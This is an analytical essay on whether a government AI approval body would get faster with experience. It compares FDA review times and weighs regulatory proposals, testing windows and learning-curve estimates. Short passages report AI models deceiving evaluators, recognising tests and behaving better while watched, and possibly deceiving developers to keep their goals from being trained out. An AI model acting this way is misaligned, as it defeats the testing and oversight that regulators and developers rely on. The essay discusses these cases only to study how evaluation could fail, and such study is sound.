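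BCG, a consulting firm, compared 691 AI devices with 6,404 similar devices cleared between 2010 and 2024. The AI devices took a median of 133 days to clear, and the others took 106. Executives and FDA sources attributed the difference to a learning curve with software and a shortage of staff who understand it. But if the agency had been learning, review times for AI devices should have fallen as it reviewed hundreds more of them.

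Keeping review times steady may have been an achievement, because the number of authorizations grew almost 19-fold in nine years and the later devices may have been harder to review. If the number of reviewers grew more slowly, each must have handled more devices, and experience may be the reason. Figures for staff hours per device would settle this. Still, hardly any of the later devices resemble a general-purpose AI model. When Zapotoczny and colleagues published their study in March 2026, the FDA had not authorized any device based on a large language model.

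### Approving changes in advance

AI software poses a further problem for regulators because its makers may want to keep improving it. *The Regulation of Medical AI* (Stern, 2022) explains that US device rules suit physical products that change only occasionally. A software change that significantly affects how a device performs has normally required a new application, even if the change makes diagnoses more accurate.

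Since then the FDA has developed a way around this, called a predetermined change control plan. It issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. A plan has three parts, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*:

- a description of the changes the company intends to make
- the methods it will use to develop and test them
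- an assessment of their likely effects

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorizes both, the company can make the listed changes without applying again, as long as it follows the agreed methods. The company can't use the plan to let a model keep learning by itself without limits, to replace the model with any other, or to give the device a new purpose.

One example is Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its maker retrained the model under a plan that the FDA had authorized with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for finding the disease and for ruling it out. The company had to test the new version on patients whose data it had not used in training, and check that the new version did no worse than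 the old one for particular groups of patients.

Without a plan for future changes, a company that wanted to retrain its model every year for five years might have to file five applications, each with a typical wait of about five months. A plan replaces them with one larger review at the start. The FDA saves time by doing fewer reviews, so the saving doesn't appear in the median time per review. But the agency has to judge in advance which changes are safe and which tests would catch an unsafe one. That is easier for a scanner's software than for a product whose abilities can change in unexpected ways.

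Few companies use these plans so far. They accompanied 28 of the 168 devices in the 2024 study, about 10% of clearances in 2025, and 12 of the 86 devices authorized in the second quarter of 2026, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). Most makers may not need one, since *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) estimates that only 20% of AI devices receive any FDA-reviewed update within two years, and that companies report retraining 1.4% of models in that time.

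Companies can also use a quicker application, the Special 510(k), for some changes. In the second quarter of 2026, the median time was 29 days for a Special 510(k) and 170.5 days for a traditional one. Companies used the special route, for example, to move software to a cloud system or extend a brain-scan tool to adolescents. As with change plans, this saves time because reviewers have a narrower question to answer.

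### Comparing the five records

| Approval system | Typical time | Direction | Cause that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's drug agency | 367 days in 2011, 313 in 2020, 290 in 2024 | Faster | More reviewers and earlier consultations, possibly with some learning |
| FDA generic drugs | About 31 months in 2012, 42 in early 2018, 26 to 29 in fiscal 2024 | Slower, then faster | Clearing the backlog, then fees and deadlines |
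| US nuclear reactors | 18 months for the Kemmerer permit, against 27 planned | Faster than planned | Deadlines and political pressure |
| US environmental impact statements | About 2.8 years in 2010, 3.6 in 2019, 2.2 in 2024 | Slower, then faster | Unclear, though added requirements may explain the rise |
| FDA devices containing AI | 154 days in 2016, 115.5 in 2018, 162 in 2024 | Roughly flat | Unclear, because growing volume may have offset any learning |

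These five cases cannot show how much approval bodies in general speed up or slow down with experience. They are not a random sample, what was measured differs from case to case, and in each one the staff, the rules or the kind of product changed as experience grew.

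## What would an AI approval body review, and how long would it take?

An AI approval body would review a developer's plans before training and its test results before release. The United States has no such body, so nobody can measure how long its reviews would take. The nearest federal arrangement is voluntary and gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days, about a tenth of the FDA's median review time of 11 months. A review lasting a month or two might fit the pace of AI development, but the developer could need much longer to produce evidence strong enough to justify approval.

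### From a computing threshold to a release decision

In *Certified Safe*, Salvador imagines a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy that can stop a developer at several points, starting before the model exists. While planning a model, the developer talks informally with the regulator about the design and the hoped-for release date. The developer then reports how much computation it expects to use in training. The review continues only for models above 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), though the regulator can also choose to review a smaller model with an unusual design. Salvador chose computation as the measure because developers can estimate it in advance and it tends to rise with risk. In 2024, no known model had reached the threshold.

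A fixed threshold would soon go out of date. Salvador cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability halves about every 8 months, while the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 24. Together, these trends halve the cost of reaching that level about every six months:

1 / (1/8 + 1/24) = 6

At that rate, abilities that cost $150 million in mid-2024 would cost about $1 million by early 2028, which matches the forecast Salvador quotes. The regulator would want to lower the threshold because dangerous models could fall below it, but also to raise it because cheaper computing would bring many more companies above it. Salvador suggests lighter requirements for less risky models but still counts this among the hardest problems.

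Next, the developer applies for permission to train. The application covers the model's design and data, the training schedule, safety measures, and security at the data centers. The developer also predicts what the model will be able to do at several points during training. A board of officials and outside experts checks these predictions closely, because they determine how much protection the model needs. If the model matches the best existing ones when training is only a third complete, the board can order a pause.

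Salvador's main reason for an early check is that a trained model is in effect a computer file, which someone could steal before its release. The rough equivalent in drug regulation is the 30 days a company must wait before its first human trial.

Training usually lasts several months, and Salvador would use that time to settle how the developer must show that the model is safe. The regulator leads on a list of requirements, called the certification basis, and the developer leads on a plan of tests to show the model meets them. In aviation, such requirements can be exact. An airliner's emergency lights, for example, must keep working for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. An AI equivalent might set a maximum rate of harmful answers on a published test of bias.

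New features bring extra requirements. The Federal Aviation Administration added 32 for the Airbus A380. If a model turns out to be able to browse the internet by itself, the regulator might require proof that it obeys websites' rules for automated visitors, and someone would have to design a test for that.

After training, the developer runs the tests and argues that the results satisfy each requirement. The regulator gets full access to the model, repeats a sample of the tests, and can run others that the developer has never seen. If the model falls short, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model, or ask for a more limited release. Changing the model means repeating many of the tests, so developers might prefer a limited release. Once satisfied, the regulator issues a document stating where and how the developer may release the model.

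After release, the developer must report harmful incidents and help the regulator retest the model as people find new ways to increase what it can do. The developer must also tell the regulator before retraining the model to fix a safety problem, though the model can normally stay in use while the developer and regulator repeat some of the tests. The regulator can inspect the developer, impose fines, and suspend or revoke approval.

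| Step | What the developer does | What the regulator does | Whose work usually sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Designs the model and reports planned computation | Gives advice | Developer |
| Permission to train | Writes the application | Checks predictions, safety and security | Developer, then regulator |
| Training | Trains the model and plans the tests | Monitors training and drafts requirements | Developer, unless the requirements are late |
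| Tests after training | Runs tests and argues from the results | Checks results as they arrive | Developer |
| Release decision | Answers questions | Repeats tests and reviews the whole case | Regulator |
| After release | Reports incidents and changes | Inspects and retests | Neither, unless a problem appears |

A developer would therefore wait for the regulator twice, once before training and once before release. Only the second wait resembles an FDA drug review. It should be shorter if the regulator checks results as they arrive, as the FDA does in a rolling review. Salvador would let the developer and the regulator set the schedule for each model.

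### What other proposals take from the FDA

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, uses medical devices rather than aircraft as its comparison. For *Safe before sale* (2023), it interviewed 20 experts and compared general-purpose AI models with the riskiest class of device the FDA regulates. It wants AI regulators to have the FDA's wide access to company information and developers to carry the burden of proof. It recommends that regulators approve each general-purpose model before it goes on the market, and separately approve some high-risk products built on these models.

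The institute also sees limits to the comparison. The FDA judges whether a device is safe and effective for a particular purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The cost of compliance could favor large companies, and regulators might depend on them for expertise. The institute cites two British regulators as benchmarks for funding: the aviation regulator, with more than 1,000 staff and £140 million in revenue, and the nuclear regulator, with about 700 staff and £90 million.

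In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, doubts that FDA methods suit general-purpose models. It thinks the methods work best on finished applications, where a regulator can check whether the product does a defined job. For the underlying models, it suggests that financial regulators' approach to systemic risk may be a better guide, because nobody can list every possible harm in advance.

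AI Now takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It most admires the FDA for making companies find out how their drugs worked in order to sell them. It would also like AI developers to show their products' benefits, since a regulator can't weigh risks against benefits without evidence of both. Salvador's scheme, by contrast, focuses on safety and security.

AI Now also distrusts the user fees that helped speed up drug reviews. The FDA must regularly account for its budget to the companies that pay the fees, and AI Now thinks this gives the industry leverage over the agency. But the Ada Lovelace Institute sees mandatory industry fees as a way to keep a regulator independent. Both could be right if the fees are compulsory and the companies have no say in how the regulator spends them.

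Daniel Carpenter, whose studies of FDA staffing and deadlines appear above, considered the same question with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Salvador draws on their paper for arguments on both sides. The arguments in favor are that a drug company needing approval for future products has a strong reason to behave well in front of the regulator, and that a regulator with higher standards than the company gives it a reason to test more.

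Their main concern is that approval works best with large samples and well-defined risks, which AI lacks. A regulator might also base its requirements on past accidents and miss a new kind of harm. The number of companies might become too large to manage, although Salvador expects the cost of training to keep it small.

Review time depends heavily on whether the regulator reviews models or applications. It could check a tool that summarizes medical records against a short list of requirements, but there might be thousands of such tools. There would be far fewer general-purpose models to review, but testing each one would have no obvious stopping point. Salvador argues for reviewing models because someone could steal one, or its developer could use it internally, before any application exists. That is a good reason to require approval at the model stage, but it doesn't resolve AI Now's point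 that nobody knows what a complete review would contain.

### What governments can require now

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* on June 2, 2026. It directs agencies to protect government systems from AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The order also sets up what looks like the start of a review. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. If a model scores above a secret threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the model is first released to "trusted partners," which include companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National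 Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation wants independent research centers to check those decisions, which would add time.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the government cannot use the order to block a release. The order explicitly gives no one the power to require licenses or permits for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*. An earlier version gave the government 90 days. The White House postponed a May signing ceremony over concerns about American competitiveness, and the final version allowed 30 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The time limit was therefore at least partly a political choice, made before anyone had experience of how long the tests would take.

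The White House finished the testing framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It had still not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). FDA guidance may save time partly by letting drug companies prepare for the agency's requirements, but AI developers can't prepare for requirements they haven't seen.

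The US and British governments also have institutes that test AI models. In late 2024, both institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The companies had agreed to the tests, and neither institute had the power to stop the releases.

California and the European Union impose legal duties on AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but they do not need the state's approval to release a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI regulation elsewhere.

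Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Salvador's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents, but doesn't need approval before release. The Act allows the Commission to restrict or withdraw a model that breaks the rules, with enforcement due to begin in August 2026. This is the strongest of the existing powers, but the Commission has to find a reason to act, whereas under Salvador's scheme the developer would have to persuade the regulator before release.

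Some American proposals would go further than current law. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each, and publish them within six months. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, much as examiners do in banks and inspectors do at nuclear plants. They could catch problems earlier than a review at the end would, and might need less time to judge a model they already knew. The Future of Life Institute's December 2026 bill is also only a proposal.

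| Measure | Is it compulsory? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | No | No |
| Tests by the US and British institutes in 2024 | No | No |
| California's 2025 law | Yes | It requires no approval |
| EU AI Act | Yes | It requires no approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Salvador's scheme | Proposal only | Yes, and it can stop training too |

### Weeks of testing and months between releases

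Developers decide how long to test their models, and the time has varied widely. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but only days with some recent models. OpenAI attributed the shorter times partly to automated tests. Salvador cites a 2024 news report that OpenAI had pressed its safety staff to rush tests to meet a launch date. A shorter test period can therefore reflect better tools, less testing, or both.

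These are some of the figures available, next to those for drugs:

| Activity | Time |
|---|---|
| Testing of some OpenAI models, reported in 2025 | Days |
| Government access under the US executive order | Up to 30 days |
| Government access in an earlier version of the order | 90 days |
| Testing of GPT-4 | 6 months |
| Training a frontier model | Several months |
| Time between new generations of models, as of 2024 | 1 to 2 years |
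| FDA review of a new drug, median in 2022 | 11 months |
| Human trials of a new drug | 6 to 7 years |

New versions now appear much more often than new generations did. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. If GPT-5 had entered an 11-month review in August 2025, it would have come out in July 2026, seven months after GPT-5.2 was ready. A regulator would therefore need a quick way to handle updates. Salvador's rule of repeating only some tests after a change would help, but it covers only models already on the market, and a large enough improvement might need a full review.

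An 11-month review is also much longer in proportion to AI development than to drug development. After the 9 to 13 years of work that precede a drug application, the review takes up only about 7% to 9% of the whole path:

11 / (13 × 12 + 11) ≈ 7%

11 / (9 × 12 + 11) ≈ 9%

If an AI model takes one to two years to develop, a review that took the same share of the total time as a drug review would last about one to two months. The 30-day limit in the executive order is at the short end of that range. Such a review would be a tolerable delay by the drug industry's standards, but this comparison doesn't show that a month is long enough to find a dangerous ability.

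### The time it takes to produce evidence

FDA reviewers mostly judge existing evidence from trials that follow a well-understood method. Darrow and colleagues found that faster reviews did not shorten the whole path from first human trial to approval. The fall in review times is therefore not evidence of how quickly an industry can learn to show that its products are safe.

AI developers can run their tests far more quickly than drug companies can run trials. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a model does something dangerous in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses. If the developer sees no failures, it needs this many independent tests:

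ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

At one minute per test, with 100 running at once, that takes five hours. A trial with 30,000 patients would take years.

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both, and AI evidence is weakest on these points. Salvador cites an experiment in which a language model deceived its evaluators. Users also get around a model's safeguards, or build software that makes it more capable than it was when the developer tested it. Unlike a patient's liver in a clinical trial, a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. If so, another million tests of the same kind would add little.

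Deciding what to test is also hard. Aviation regulators can require that a rocket launch's expected number of casualties from certain hazards be no more than 0.0001, because they have long experience of how rockets fail. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for the risk that a new AI model helps cause a catastrophe. Salvador considers it a deep, unsolved problem to write a complete list of requirements, and another to prove that a model meets them. Standard tests also become obsolete within a few years, once most new models get nearly full marks. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) warns that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing.

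The slow part of AI approval may be developing tests that a regulator has good reason to trust. If the regulator requires such tests from the start, the first applicants could wait years for researchers to develop them, even if officials review applications quickly. If it accepts today's tests, it could decide in weeks but might approve a dangerous model. The FDA faces a milder version of this choice with accelerated approval, where a later trial can usually show whether the drug works.

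Salvador suggests that early requirements could rely more on broad principles than on exact test scores, because regulators have little experience and models are poorly understood. That would let the scheme begin before the science is ready. But officials might argue for weeks over whether a developer has reduced a risk far enough, whereas they can check a test score in minutes. The regulator's own reviews would therefore probably take longest in the early years.

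## Would an AI approval body get faster as it gained experience?

An AI approval body would probably get faster over its first few reviews, but the FDA's record cannot show by how much, and the gains could fade as models change. The best-supported causes of faster reviews at the FDA are staffing and deadlines. Neither requires experience, so a well-funded AI regulator could have both in its first year.

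### Which causes of speed would carry over?

| Cause | Effect on FDA reviews | Would it work for AI? | Does it take experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More staff | Probably large, together with deadlines | Yes, if the regulator can hire the right people | No |
| Deadlines | Probably large, once missing them had consequences | Yes | No |
| Earlier contact | Plausible, but partly moves work to before the application | Yes | No |
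| Guidance | Good evidence only for devices | Partly, because it could soon be out of date | Some |
| Standard procedures | Plausible, with little direct evidence | Yes | Some |
| Accumulated evaluations | No close equivalent, since each drug needs new trials | Yes, until the tests wear out | Yes |

More staff would help an AI regulator, as they helped the FDA, because applications would spend less time waiting for a reviewer. But people with the right skills are scarce. *Certified Safe* cites figures showing that about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government, compared with about 9% of all people with doctorates. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also expects experts to be hard to hire, but notes that the British and American AI institutes have recruited well by most accounts.

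A lack of money could be just as big a problem. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has often had bipartisan support, but Ball wrote in 2025 that Congress had not given it enough money to do its job properly. An underfunded AI regulator would resemble the FDA before it collected user fees.

An AI approval body could easily copy the FDA's deadlines, but it would also need consequences for missing them. The FDA missed its 180-day limit for decades, then generally met its new targets once its fees were at stake. Under the voluntary 30-day window described in Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), officials face no comparable pressure, because they can let the 30 days pass without deciding anything.

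Early contact might work better for AI than for drugs because there are only a handful of developers, so the same officials could follow each model from planning to release. As at the FDA, though, some of the time saved during the review would instead be spent before it began.

Guidance is harder to carry over to AI. The FDA published guidance on drug-eluting stents six years after receiving its first application for one, and AI developers go through several generations of models in that time. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect legal constraints on agency rulemaking to be among the largest obstacles to approval regulation of AI. FDA guidance avoids some of these constraints because it isn't binding, and an AI regulator could also issue nonbinding guidance.

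Companies also have to be able to read the guidance. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), large companies had seen the White House's unpublished testing framework by September 2026, but most open-source developers had not. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that even the definition of a frontier model was unclear in July.

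Officials seem to be gaining experience informally. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with separate approval for each customer. The advocacy group ARI (2026) goes further, saying the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." If so, officials may be learning from each case, but other developers cannot learn what to prepare.

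Standard procedures could save time from the start. Outside evaluators currently have to negotiate access with each developer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that shared standards would shorten these negotiations, and proposes three levels of access. For a minor update, evaluators might only send the model questions and read its answers. For a significant jump in capability, they would see some of its internal workings, and for the largest jumps they would get full access, including the ability to retrain it.

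### Why an AI regulator might learn quickly

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count only five to ten American companies at the frontier. If five companies each applied once a year, after four years each would have made four applications and the regulator would have reviewed 20. The best evidence of learning at the FDA is that companies with more past applications won approval sooner, and nearly all applications to an AI regulator would come from companies that had applied before.

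Salvador adds that the regulator would build up a private record of experiments, ways of checking them, and views on each company's reliability. Developers keep most of this secret from one another, so the regulator could soon know things about the field that no single applicant does.

The speed of AI tests should also help reviewers learn. If a reviewer doubts a result, the developer can often repeat the test within hours or days, so the reviewer soon finds out whether the doubt was justified. But officials would still have to wait for evidence from real use to learn whether they had been right to approve a model.

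The biggest advantage may be that developers and regulators can reuse automated tests. A drug company can't run an old trial on a new drug without recruiting new patients, but a regulator can run last year's test on this year's model for little more than the cost of the computing. Suppose a review needs 20 tests, and each takes 10 working days to build and one day to run and check. The first review takes 220 days of staff time:

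20 × (10 + 1) = 220

If all 20 tests still work for the next model, the second review takes only 20 days. This is the strongest form of Salvador's argument, and drug regulation has no equivalent.

Salvador also suggests that trusted developers could supply some of the tests, so the regulator would need only a few senior experts to supervise. That would save scarce staff, but a developer's tests may miss the same dangers that the developer missed when building the model.

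AI tools could help reviewers too, for example by reading thousands of test transcripts and picking out the worrying ones. Ball finds it hard to imagine governing AI without using AI, but expects government agencies to adopt it slowly. The regulator would also need a way to check the tools, particularly if they came from the companies it was reviewing. Better tools would speed up a new regulator as much as an old one, so any gain from them would not come from experience.

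### How experience goes out of date

Half of those 20 tests might be useless by the time the next model arrives. In that case, the second review would take 120 days:

10 × (10 + 1) + 10 × 1 = 120

If half the tests stop being useful between each review and the next, every review after the first takes 120 days, so the regulator gets much faster after its first review but doesn't improve after that.

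Tests of AI models quickly become too easy to be useful. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, went from almost too hard to almost too easy in about five years. Salvador reports that one of the best models from before 2020 scored 32.4%, while by 2024 the top score was 90%, slightly above the estimate for human experts.

A test can also stop being useful before models get full marks. SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix problems in real software. According to the research group Epoch AI in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

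A test that checks whether a model refuses to help with a crime remains useful to a regulator even when every model passes, just as the rule on aircraft emergency lights remains useful although airliners normally comply. But if the regulator relies on a test to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the test stops being useful for that purpose once every new model can do its tasks. The regulator then has to find a harder test or judge the developer's safeguards instead, which is a different and probably longer review.

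Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite experiments suggesting that advanced models might deceive their developers to avoid having their goals trained out of them, though researchers dispute what this implies about behavior in ordinary use. A test could work well on five models, making officials more confident in it, and then fail on a sixth that has learned to recognize it. Charnock and colleagues explain that access to a model's written reasoning can help evaluators check whether a poor result reflects a real limit or a refusal.

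As AI systems gained new abilities, a regulator would have new things to check. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that does better on many tasks when it has more time to think before answering, so a test that allowed it little time could miss what it can do with more. Developers have also begun to combine many small models into teams, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that such a team is safer than one large model just because each member took less computation to train. A regulator with five years' experience of testing single models would still have to work out how to test a team.

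Officials may at least get some warning of what a new model can do. Caputo (2025) explains that they can roughly predict its abilities from the resources used to train it. These predictions become less reliable when developers change their training methods, as OpenAI did with o1.

Evaluators also need time with each model to adapt their tests. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluation group Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In September 2026, Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the British institute would not get to test new models from either company. An approval body with legal powers would avoid this problem, but a voluntary one could lose access to new models, its main source of experience, at any time.

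The regulator could also lose its experienced staff. Technology companies pay more than governments, and they would especially value someone who has reviewed several rivals' models. The Pentagon has had this problem with cybersecurity specialists for years. Its acting head said in 2019, "We really get out-recruited" (quoted in Salvador).

### Is a model the right thing to approve?

Counting reviews only makes sense if it is clear what the regulator is reviewing. Ball doubts that "the model" is a stable enough unit. In 2025 developers were already changing their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, almost every week to add features or fix bugs. Researchers are also working on models that keep learning while people use them, which would have no final version to approve.

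Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that it makes sense to regulate each drug individually because drug development is slow and changes little from year to year. Once a drug is on the market, its maker can't usually make it more dangerous by changing something at headquarters. A bank, however, can make a safe product risky overnight through a failure in its own processes, and they think AI developers are more like banks. Some dangers, such as a spy among the staff or the theft of a valuable training method, don't come from any one model.

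They also ask what would count as a new model. Developers often make new models by retraining or combining old ones, or by adding software around them. Reviewing every small change would be unworkable, so the regulator would need a general rule for which changes to review, and that rule could easily miss the ones that matter.

They propose regulating the company. Rules might apply, for example, to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The developer would report regularly on dangerous abilities it had found. It would also report any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or dangerous, whether it called the result a new model, an update or something else.

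A few months earlier, two legal researchers, Arnold and Bernardo (2025), had taken the opposite view in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, arguing that the distinctive risks come from the models and not from their makers, who vary a lot. They prefer thresholds based on the computation used in training, combined with other measures, because computation is fairly easy to measure and hard to disguise. To handle near-identical models, they would let developers cover similar versions with one set of paperwork. They accept that any threshold will go out of date, and call for regular updates under a fixed procedure so that companies know when to expect them.

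Some laws already allow for updates. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the European Commission can change the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act, while California's law requires only an annual reassessment. The center wants a federal definition that is based on what models can do and that officials would revise as models improve. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends computing thresholds as the best available way to limit the burden of regulation.

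Updating a threshold answers only part of Ball's objection, because it can keep the right models under review but doesn't settle whether a change to an approved model needs another review. Regulating companies also leaves a gap, because small companies may eventually be able to build dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to that problem.

The two approaches can work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves suggest that training one sufficiently large model could bring all of a developer's risky activities under the rules. A regulator could then supervise the company continuously and require approval only for large jumps in ability. It would still have to define a large jump, but when one came, it would already know the company's tests, security and staff. An article in Lawfare describes another company-level arrangement, which it says the executive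 branch is actively considering. All frontier developers would have to follow the rules of an industry body under government supervision.

Supervising companies would make officials familiar with each applicant, which is the kind of learning best supported by the FDA evidence. That familiarity could also make officials too trusting, and Ball warns that regulators of complex technologies tend to defer to the companies' expertise.

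### What a learning curve would predict

Economists and engineers often describe learning with a simple formula:

T(n) = T(1) · n^(−b)

T(n) is the time taken by the nth review, and b measures how fast the regulator learns. Each time the number of reviews doubles, the time per review is multiplied by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, every doubling cuts the time by about 20%, so the second review takes about 80% as long as the first and the fourth takes about 64% as long.

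It is tempting to calculate b from the FDA's figures. Suppose that learning caused the whole fall from 32.5 months to 11, and that experience began in 1980. The FDA approved about 23 drugs a year at that time, and had approved 1,355 by the end of 2022:

11 / 32.5 = (1,355 / 23)^(−b), so b ≈ 0.27

Each doubling would then cut review time by 17%.

But the FDA had been reviewing drugs for decades before 1980. If it had already approved 500 drugs, its total rose only from 523 to 1,855, which is less than two doublings. Each doubling would then have to cut review time by 45% to explain the same fall. With a more realistic 800 earlier approvals, the cut would have to be above 50%.

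Learning also can't have caused the whole fall in review times. By Berndt and colleagues' estimate, causes other than PDUFA account for 38% of the fall between 1991 and 2002. As a rough illustration, the last row of the table shows the result if learning caused 38% of the whole fall since 1980, measured on a logarithmic scale, with the count again starting at 23 approvals. The last two columns apply each result to an AI regulator whose first review takes six months and whose total number of reviews then doubles three times, from one to eight.

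| Assumption about the FDA | b | Cut per doubling | Cut after three doublings | Eighth AI review (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All learning, no experience before 1980 | 0.27 | 17% | 42% | 3.5 |
| All learning, 500 earlier approvals | 0.86 | 45% | 83% | 1.0 |
| 38% learning, no experience before 1980 | 0.10 | 7% | 19% | 4.9 |

The eighth review could take from one month to almost five, depending on assumptions that can't be tested with the FDA's review times. The formula will fit any two points, so its fit to 1980 and 2022 is not evidence that learning made reviews faster.

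The curves fit the years in between less well. The first predicts a review time of about 16.5 months by October 1992, when the FDA had approved 296 of the drugs. The actual median was 23.8 months for 1987–92 and still 18.5 for the next five years. The second curve is closer for 1992 but predicts about 14 months in 2012, when the actual median had been around 10 for a decade. Neither curve predicts a sharp drop when Congress passes a law on user fees.

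The FDA series therefore can't supply a learning rate for an AI regulator. The formula can still show what would help or hinder learning. A new regulator starts with no completed reviews, so its first doublings of experience come quickly. At four reviews a year, it reaches eight reviews after two years, but needs two more years to reach 16 and another four to reach 32. Most of the gain should come early, as Stern also found for medical devices.

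The formula assumes that nobody forgets and that old lessons stay useful. Suppose instead that half the value of past experience disappears each year, because tests wear out, models change and staff leave. With four new reviews a year, useful experience levels off at the equivalent of eight reviews:

S = 4 + S/2, so S = 8

On the first curve, review time would then never fall more than 42% below its starting point, however long the regulator existed.

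Dividing the work among several regulators has a similar effect. Ball proposes that the government authorize competing private regulators, and that developers get some protection from lawsuits in return for choosing one. If four such bodies shared 32 reviews equally, each would have done only eight, two doublings fewer than a single regulator. Salvador criticizes an earlier proposal of this kind partly because private regulators would have little reason to share what they learned and might close down. Competition could still make them faster, for instance by rewarding those that adopt better tools.

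### How to design for speed

The most useful step would be to hire enough staff before a backlog forms. Suppose five applications arrive each year and the staff can review only four. After four years, four applications are waiting, and a new applicant waits a year before its review starts. To clear that backlog in two years while keeping up with new applications, the regulator would need enough staff for seven reviews a year. Having enough staff for five reviews a year from the start would have prevented the backlog. User fees would arrive only with the first applications, so Congress would have to pay for the first reviewers.

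The regulator should also publish guidance before the first applications arrive, even if it has to revise it soon after. Developers need to know what kinds of danger they must test for, what access officials will want and how strong the evidence must be. The regulator can still keep the exact test questions secret, since they would lose their value if they ended up in a model's training data. After the first approval, it could publish as much of its reasoning as security allows, because that decision is likely to settle many questions for later applicants.

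Good records would help an approval body keep what its staff have learned after they leave. The records should include the tests and their results, the reasons for each decision, and when and why each test stopped working. Keeping old models available would also help. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators need continued access to a model to repeat earlier results, even after a newer version replaces it. Officials could also run a new test on older models to see whether a worrying ability is new or earlier tests missed it.

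The records should include how many hours staff spend on each part of a review. The regulator could then compare similar tasks over time to measure its own learning rate, and tell whether a review was shorter because staff had become more efficient or because they were checking less.

Finally, the regulator needs deadlines that require a decision but do not force approval. Automatic approval after a missed deadline, as under the 1938 drug law, would be dangerous for AI because a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot get every copy back. When time runs out, officials should be able to approve the model, refuse it with a full list of problems, allow a limited release, or take a short extension for a stated reason. Officials might still rush to approve models just before the deadline, a practice that may have led to safety problems with drugs. Congress could reduce the pressure to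 rush by judging the regulator on more than the share of deadlines it meets, and by counting a well-explained refusal as meeting the deadline.
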